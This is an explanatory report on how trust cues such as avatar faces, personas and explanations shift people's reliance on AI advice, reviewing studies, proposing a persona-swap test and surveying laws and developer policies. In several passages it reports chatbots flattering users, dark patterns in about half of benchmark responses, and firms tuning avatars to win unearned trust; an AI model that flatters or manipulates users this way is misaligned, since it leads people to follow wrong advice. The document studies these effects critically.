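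## What do these cues do to calibrated reliance?

A trust cue that makes people follow an AI system more often will help those who were ignoring good advice, but it will lead those who were already accepting bad advice to accept more of it. Whether decisions improve depends on how reliable the system is compared with the user, and on how much damage its mistakes do.

### Measuring reliance

A user's follow rate is the share of a system's answers that the user acts on. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures both only when the user first gave a different answer from the system's, because a user who already agreed would probably have given that answer anyway.

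Discrimination is how well users tell right answers from wrong ones:

*discrimination = follow rate when the AI is right − follow rate when the AI is wrong*

Average trust doesn't measure whether reliance is calibrated. Suppose two people use a system that is right half the time, and each follows 60% of its answers. One follows 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so her discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is zero. The other follows 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so his is 60 percentage points. They might report the same trust in a survey, and a log of how often they followed the system would show the same rate for both.

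### When more trust helps

Suppose a user is right 55% of the time when working alone and follows 60% of an AI system's answers. The company then gives the system a more trustworthy-seeming persona, and the user follows 80% of its answers on every kind of question. If following is unrelated to whether the AI or the user is right, then:

*accuracy = follow rate × AI's accuracy + (1 − follow rate) × user's own accuracy*

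| AI's accuracy | User's final accuracy, following 60% | User's final accuracy, following 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 73% | 79% |
| 35% | 43% | 39% |

The user follows right and wrong answers equally often, so discrimination is zero throughout. The persona helps when the AI is more accurate than the user and hurts when the AI is less accurate.

An uninformative cue can therefore help people who trust a good system too little, and experts can be among them. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors make a diagnosis, see an AI's suggestion and then decide again. When the doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

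A general-purpose assistant usually has the same face for the kinds of questions it answers well and the kinds it answers badly. If the user in the example asks equal numbers of each, the new persona raises overall accuracy from 58% to 59%. A company that looked only at the average would miss the four-point loss on the questions where the AI does badly. A user with calibrated reliance would follow the AI on every question of the first kind and none of the second, and would be right 70% of the time.

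Whether the persona helps also depends on how much damage each mistake does. In 100 questions of the first kind, the persona leads the user to follow 20 more of the AI's answers. The AI gets three of those 20 questions wrong, while the user alone would have got nine wrong. The persona still does harm overall if each of the AI's mistakes does more than three times as much damage as one of the user's own. This could happen if people who are unsure tend to wait or ask someone else, but act at once on a confident answer.

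In practice, people usually follow right answers more often than wrong ones, because they know enough to reject some of the wrong ones. A cue can reduce this gap, or discrimination, even if it is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. Suppose users follow 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a warmer persona persuades them to follow half of the answers of each kind that they would have refused. They now follow 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, so discrimination falls from 40 points to 20. If the system is right half the time, the persona does more harm than good, because most of the answers users had been refusing were wrong.

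### Learning from results

People can correct how much they rely on a system if they find out whether its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

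In the first four chats, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each chat, and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth chat.

| Fifth question | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
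|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | no | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | no | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong, but four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to reliance when people received no feedback. The last two rows give the stronger comparison because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two rows come from separate experiments.

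Feedback also had a downside. When participants were confident and right, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so the 67% who trusted its good record gave up a correct answer. A record helps only if the system's next answer is about as reliable as its earlier ones.

Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used both GPT-5 and human advisers, people who disagreed with the AI in their first chat switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record raised reliance on the AI only slightly, if at all, whereas mistakes lowered it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in language models rather than gain it.

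This limits how much a trustworthy face could add at first. If people already switch to the AI's answer 83% of the time, a face could raise that by at most 17 points. A face might matter more later, if it made people slower to lose trust after the AI makes mistakes. Nobody tested that here, because the advisers had no faces or voices.

People can sometimes spot a wrong answer without feedback, but mainly when they already feel sure of the right one. Jones and colleagues pooled the chats in which the AI's track record gave no clue to whether its current answer was right. People adopted that answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, so discrimination, the gap between the two, was 10 percentage points. According to their statistical model, discrimination was about 1 point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for those who had been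 90% confident. Most people ask an AI about things they are unsure of, which is probably where they are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even when people rejected an adviser's wrong answers, they kept relying on it. In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones during the first four chats, counting only cases where they had initially disagreed with it. Yet by the fifth chat, those whose adviser had always been wrong relied on it at least as much as the others did. In the first experiment, participants who had seen four mistakes rated the AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about.

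The AI's manner may have mattered too. Participants it flattered in its first message were more likely to end up agreeing with it, even after accounting for how they had opened the conversation. But this is a correlation, and the AI may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade.

Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and all five chats took place in one sitting. The AI was also instructed to argue for its assigned answer, so it may have defended its mistakes more skilfully than an ordinary system would. People with money at stake, or months of experience with a system, might learn faster.

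They might also have much worse feedback to learn from. In the experiments, feedback arrived within minutes and was always correct. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice can take a long time to appear, and that a failed job application may have nothing to do with the AI's help. Similarly, a patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway, and a mistake in a will may cause no trouble until the person who wrote it has died. Someone who buys a boiler never learns how the alternatives would have performed, and may not buy another for 15 years. In these settings, users have little to judge an answer by except its wording and the persona that delivers it.

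### Explanations and false trust

Explanations come with the answer, so users don't have to wait to find out what happened. They might help people notice mistakes or just make every answer more convincing.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people a language model's answers to hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged whether each of eight answers, four of which were wrong, was right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers. The last column shows the difference between the two acceptance rates.

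| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more, so they became better at telling the two apart. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which makes this the best choice of the five when a wrong answer could do serious damage. All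 of this is tentative, because with 25 people per group, even the difference between 6.2 and 21.0 points could be chance.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided argument. False trust is also a poor way to detect the effect of an uninformative cue. In the worked example, where the AI is right 85% of the time, a user who accepts 80% of its answers instead of 60% accepts a third more wrong answers, but false trust stays at 15%.

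Links to sources may help people calibrate their reliance on AI more than explanations do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but raised agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links instead raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

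Discrimination was therefore −11 points with neither explanations nor links, about −5 with explanations and about +5 with links. It was negative without either cue because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible. People clicked on a link in only about 28% of cases, so most of the benefit probably came from a minority who checked. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas fake or irrelevant links could make an answer look better supported without helping anyone check it.

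### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried matching the explanation to the user's trust. Participants worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI gave an argument for its next answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave a reason its next answer might be wrong.

In the most realistic version, the language model LLaMA-3.1 helped people answer school science questions, with 30 people in each group. The argument for the answer reduced under-reliance when trust was low from 65.1% to 44.4%. The argument against it reduced over-reliance when trust was high from 56.4% to 42.4%. Across both situations, the accuracy of final decisions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. In related experiments with a simulated AI, giving everyone the same explanations all the time generally worked less well.

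Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Making users wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high, although they received no new information. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

This method would be hard to use outside the laboratory because few people rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the interaction, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. None of their methods was good at identifying when trust was very high or very low. Participants also received immediate feedback, which users often lack in the settings where over-reliance is hardest to notice.

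The method also treats trust based on a good record the same as trust based on a pleasant face. Someone who rightly trusts an excellent system would keep hearing reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They also warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people. A company could detect that a user's trust was falling and make the avatar's voice warmer instead of giving the user a better argument.

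### Telling people to ignore faces

Another approach is to tell people that faces are a poor guide to character. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020), in *Can we reduce facial biases?*, tested this with mock verdicts in small-claims disputes, such as who should pay for a damaged stereo. Each case file described the evidence and showed photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant, which the researchers had altered so that one man looked trustworthy and the other did not. In a first test, participants found untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty about 8 percentage points more often than trustworthy-looking ones.

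In the next experiment, 979 people in three groups read a short text before judging the cases. Two groups read that impressions from faces are often inaccurate and can lead to unfair decisions, and the third read about the geography of Scotland. One of the first two groups had first tried to pick out the convicted criminal in ten pairs of faces, and the researchers told everyone in it that they had got only four right.

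Both interventions slightly weakened people's belief that faces reveal personality, but neither significantly reduced the bias in their verdicts. The gap in guilty verdicts was 7.8 points for those who read about Scotland, 11.3 for those who read about faces and 6.7 for those who also took the test.

These results are good evidence that the text alone did not remove the bias, but much weaker evidence about the text combined with the test. The margin of error for the group given both is so wide that the true effect could range from almost eliminating the bias to increasing it by more than half.

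Jaeger and colleagues then ran an experiment with 975 people in which some gave a verdict on the evidence alone, then saw the photographs and could change their minds. Most kept their first verdict. But most of those who changed it moved in the direction the faces suggested, and on average the bias was larger than when people saw the faces from the start. An AI system that gave its answer in plain text before its avatar appeared might have the same problem if users could still reconsider after seeing the face.

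The lesson may be easier to accept for avatars than for people, because a company could obviously have put a different face on the same software. But understanding this may not be enough to change people's decisions. Participants in the court experiment became a little more sceptical of faces, although there was no clear sign of this in their verdicts.

Practice may work better than instruction. *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments* (Hong, Chua and Freeman, 2023) used the same court cases after a short training task. Trained participants saw 20 faces with descriptions of behaviour that mostly contradicted their looks. For example, a trustworthy-looking man might have taken a bribe, and an untrustworthy-looking one might volunteer at a homeless shelter. A control group saw the same faces with names.

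Among the 395 participants, the defendants' faces influenced the control group's verdicts but had no significant effect on the trained group's. Hong and colleagues' estimates suggest that the influence of faces was about 70% smaller in the trained group, although they describe it as eliminated. The difference between the groups was only modestly significant (p = 0.03). They did not register their plans in advance, used only white men's faces and do not know how long the effect of the training lasts.

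Users could learn the same lesson if they saw enough trustworthy-looking avatars give bad answers. But they would first have to find out that the answers were bad, which they often can't do with medical or legal advice.

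## What could designers, evaluators and lawmakers require?

Users often can't find out that an avatar gave them bad advice, so designers, evaluators and lawmakers are better placed to deal with trust cues. Designers can limit how much tuning strengthens these cues, and evaluators can measure whether a persona leads people to follow wrong answers. Current laws mostly require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI. They would rarely apply to a trustworthy-looking face on an unreliable system unless it caused serious harm.

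### Limiting what tuning can change

Leaving perceived trustworthiness out of the reward is the easiest option, but it would achieve little by itself because none of the six published systems described earlier lists it as a reward. Ratings of overall preference can still favour trust cues, just as they favoured attractive faces in image generators.

Developers can also hide the avatar's identity from the people who rate its behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did by showing every expression on the same head shape. Raters of a voice assistant could hear all its answers in one standard voice. Transcripts would be cheaper, but readers and listeners often prefer different answers. Hiding the identity doesn't stop raters from rewarding a broader smile, and it may also hide real faults, such as an expression that looks fine on the test head but odd on the avatar's own.

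A stricter option is to fix the persona first and then tune only the answers. In the convergence model, a cue rises in proportion to how much it varies, so a fixed cue does not rise. The developer gives up some improvements that users would value, such as more natural expressions, but could still improve lip-syncing by comparing the avatar with recordings of real speech. A developer could defeat the purpose by picking the most trusted of 1,000 faces before fixing the persona. Drawing the face at random from those with average trust ratings would prevent this.

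Companies could also stop tuning faces and voices for each user. Since users share at most about half of their stable preferences among faces, giving everyone the same face would remove at least half of the possible gain in perceived trustworthiness. Some users would lose a face they like. Any such limit should exempt changes that help people understand the system, such as slower speech. As a compromise, companies could offer a short menu of faces. A person's favourite of five random faces is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above that person's average rating, compared with 1.9 for the favourite of 20.

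### Making the face informative

All these options are meant to limit the effect of an uninformative cue on users. Developers could instead make the cue informative by tying the avatar's visible confidence to the system's measured accuracy. The avatar would appear confident on the kinds of questions the system usually gets right, and hesitant on the others.

Consider again the user who is right 55% of the time alone and asks equal numbers of two kinds of questions, on which the AI is right 85% and 35% of the time. Suppose the avatar's manner leads the user to follow 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second:

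*first kind: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%*

*second kind: 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 55% = 51%*

The user is now right 66.5% of the time, up from 59% with the trustworthy-seeming persona in the earlier example. Perfect calibration between the two kinds would give 70%.

This is the most useful option, but it also takes the most work. The company has to measure accuracy separately for each kind of question, and do so again whenever it changes the model. Users also follow more of the 15% of answers that the system gets wrong on the first kind of question. And if users prefer a confident avatar, tuning on their approval would gradually remove the hesitation, so the developer has to keep this behaviour out of the tuning. A plain percentage on the screen might work as well as a hesitant voice and would be harder to misread.

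### Optimising for what happens later

A more ambitious proposal would change what the whole system optimises. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers of language models should offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. This mode would be for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions, and providers would keep ordinary preference tuning for tasks such as coding. Users would choose whether the system acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. A coach could challenge users but would have to explain why, and they could overrule it.

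Training AI to support well-being is difficult because well-being is slow to measure. Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting users to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether users later regretted what they did.

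For avatars, the third signal has an advantage over immediate approval, because a face that leads more people to follow wrong answers might lose no approval but should cause more regret. In the example where the AI is right 35% of the time, the more trusted persona lowered users' accuracy from 43% to 39%. A company that tuned on results could therefore learn to drop that persona. It would keep the persona on a system that was right 85% of the time, where the persona helped.

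But the company would need about 2,370 results per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting that four-point difference, and many results take months or never become clear. People might also report less regret because they liked the avatar. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up data can be biased and threaten privacy, and that a company's idea of well-being can be paternalistic. They propose collecting little data, asking for consent and letting users leave the mode. They report no experiment, so we don't yet know whether such a mode would help people. One of their smaller requests, that providers disclose what each mode is optimised for, would be easy to apply to avatars now.

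### What existing benchmarks measure

Benchmarks of manipulative design mostly test what chatbots write. The best known is DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), which tests for "dark patterns", meaning designs that push users towards things they don't want. According to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), Kran and colleagues gave 660 prompts to 14 language models, and 48% of the responses contained at least one dark pattern.

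*AI Watchdog* (2026) tests software that warns users about dark patterns during a conversation. The researchers scripted chats about planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. They inserted flattery, bias towards a brand, and false claims of human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread. Human coders then checked 150 messages, 51 of which contained a scripted dark pattern.

Neither benchmark includes faces or voices, and it appears that no other published benchmark of manipulative design does either. Software that scores only the words would give an answer the same score whether the avatar looked stern or smiled while giving it.

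*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) treats humanlike design as deceptive when it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency or selfhood, even if the designer didn't intend this. Its levels are meant to help designers decide how much of this deception suits a particular use. But an avatar that is openly artificial and claims no feelings can still win trust the system hasn't earned.

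### A persona-swap test

Evaluators could measure this directly by giving people the same answers through different personas:

1. Choose questions that real users ask. For each one, take a right answer and a wrong answer that the system has actually produced.
2. Record both answers with each persona, using the same words. The personas should include the one that the company plans to release and a plainer alternative.
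3. Assign each participant to one persona at random, and show a mixture of right and wrong answers.
4. Have participants answer each question themselves, then see the system's answer, then decide. Let them search the web, and record whether they do.
5. Where a participant first disagreed with the system, compare how often people followed right and wrong answers, the gap between the two (discrimination), and how often they checked.

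Participants should not learn which answers were right until the end, because feedback would teach them to rely on the system's record. Evaluators should use several faces of each type, so that the result doesn't depend on one face. If the company tunes a face for each user, the test should compare each participant's own face with one tuned for somebody else, because a panel of strangers might find both unremarkable.

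The required sample depends on the smallest effect that matters. To detect a rise in the follow rate from 60% to 65%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each persona needs:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 independent decisions*

One person's decisions are not independent, because some people follow almost every answer they are given. If each participant judges ten wrong answers, and any two of their decisions correlate at 0.2, the sample has to be 2.8 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.2). That makes about 4,100 decisions per persona, from roughly 410 people.

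Measuring a change in discrimination takes more data, because it combines four follow rates. Suppose the new persona raises the follow rate for wrong answers from 60% to 65% and leaves the rate for right answers at 80%. Detecting the resulting five-point fall in discrimination takes about 2,470 independent decisions for each combination of persona and correctness, or nearly 9,900 in total.

A persona should pass only if the whole margin of error for the increase in how often people follow wrong answers falls below a limit set in advance, such as five percentage points. If a persona could pass just because the difference was not statistically significant, a company could pass by testing very few people. If the persona has no effect and people follow 60% of wrong answers, about 1,510 independent decisions per persona would give it an 80% chance of passing.

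Choosing how many wrong answers to include in the test involves a trade-off. If half the answers are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than real users, who see fewer mistakes. If only a tenth are wrong, evaluators need many more participants, because each one provides much less information about wrong answers. A company could avoid some of these problems by comparing personas on its own users, but it should not give them wrong answers on purpose, and it would often not know which of its real answers were wrong.

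### Current laws

No major law deals specifically with trustworthy-looking faces, but several rules could apply in some cases.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a trusted face on an unreliable system? | What must someone show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | in force | only in serious cases | a distorted decision and significant harm, actual or likely; not intent |
| EU disclosure duty | in force | only if users aren't told it is an AI | missing disclosure; not intent or harm |
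| California SB 243 | in force | only if a companion chatbot lacks a required AI notice | missing notice; an injury, for a user to sue |
| California SB 1119 | signed; main duties start in July 2027 | possibly, where children face foreseeable harm | a violation; actual harm, for a child to sue |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | in force | possibly, for companion-style services | providers must assess safety before launch |
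| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | in force | possibly | a misleading practice that matters to consumers, or substantial injury; not intent |

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which must hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link.

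Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply when the company did not intend to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting weaknesses such as cognitive biases, which a face tuned for approval plausibly does. The other conditions are harder to meet. If a face raises the share of people who follow a wrong answer from 50% to 51%, it changes one decision in a hundred, and a regulator would struggle to call that a substantial effect on behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, misleading errors also don't make a generative system prohibited under the guidelines if the provider has warned users about them.

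The ban would fit best if a company's own tests showed that a medical avatar led patients to follow dangerous answers, and the company released it unchanged. A company that finds such an effect by accident has some protection if it took suitable steps to prevent or reduce the effect. Either side could therefore use the persona-swap test as evidence.

Article 50 applies much more widely but requires less. EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. An operator must also tell users if it uses software that recognises their emotions, perhaps to adjust the avatar's expression. The law firm CMS gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

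The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avatars and voice assistants among the systems covered. The Commission intends the duty to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. A notice that a system is AI probably won't do much of either, because the same notice appears on a system that is right 85% of the time and on one that is right 35%. When Long and colleagues told people that AI had generated a profile picture, they found the person in it about as trustworthy as before. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people switched to an AI's answer more often than to a human adviser's, so the notice might even increase reliance.

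California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for customer service, such as an avatar on an insurer's help page. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours. For other users, it must give notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The operator of an obviously artificial avatar therefore doesn't have to notify adults, however unreliable the avatar is, and the notices for minors don't have to mention reliability.

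The state's newer law goes further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The law requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from telling children that the chatbots are human or conscious, claiming a special understanding of children, or flattering them excessively (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These rules cover what a chatbot communicates, but a face can seem trustworthy without communicating any of those things.

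The same law defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially impairs users' autonomy, decisions or choices. An avatar's face could meet that definition, but the law bans dark patterns only in the design of safety features and controls. Operators must also assess a chatbot's design for foreseeable physical or financial harm to children, which could include harm from trusting it too much. They must repeat the assessment after an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. A slightly kinder resting face might not count as a material change, although the persona-swap test could show that it changed what children did.

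China's rules apply to what the government calls anthropomorphic interaction services. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain that the draft rules targeted addiction and other psychological harms from companions and chatbots. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes them as rules for "emotional interaction services" that limit how models behave and make providers liable for violations. That description fits a companion with a comforting face better than an avatar that answers tax questions, even if the avatar's wrong answers do more harm.

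Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that providers must assess safety and report to regulators before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. This approach would suit trust cues well because providers must do the assessment even if nobody has been harmed. A regulator could add a persona-swap test to it, and a service with 100,000 monthly users could easily recruit the few hundred people needed for each persona.

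In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend to. Dressing an avatar in a doctor's white coat might imply medical expertise, but giving it a pleasant face implies no specific claim that a court could find false.

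Unfairness may be the better argument. The commission has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so a one-point rise across ten million users fits this test more easily than the EU's ban. Users also can't easily avoid an influence they don't notice. But the company could argue that the same face benefited other users by persuading them to follow right answers.

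### Developers' own policies

Some developers' published policies come closer than these laws to requiring that an AI earn people's trust. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It wants them to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about our well-being is. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to be sycophantic.

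These policies mainly govern how a model behaves. If another company adds a face to the model's finished answers, users may trust the face too much even when the model follows its policy. A developer could address this in its terms of use, for example by requiring customers to test any avatar they use to present the model's medical, legal or financial advice.

### The case for friendly faces

There are good reasons not to restrict trustworthy-looking avatars too tightly. Every interface has some appearance, and even a plain text box may look serious or official. A rule requiring a neutral face would need someone to define "neutral", and people judge faces too differently to agree on a definition. The persona-swap test avoids this problem because it only compares the available personas with one another.

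Friendly design may also help people who would otherwise avoid a useful system. Suppose someone is right 55% of the time alone and refuses to use an AI that is right 85% of the time. Following 60% of the AI's answers would raise their accuracy by 18 percentage points. If they do so because the AI has a pleasant face, that gain is far larger than the four-point loss in the earlier example with the unreliable system.

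This is a strong argument against banning friendly faces, but it works only where the system is more accurate than the people using it. A requirement could therefore let companies use an appealing persona for the kinds of questions on which they had shown that the system outperforms its users. For other questions, they would have to show that whichever persona they used didn't lead people to follow more wrong answers.
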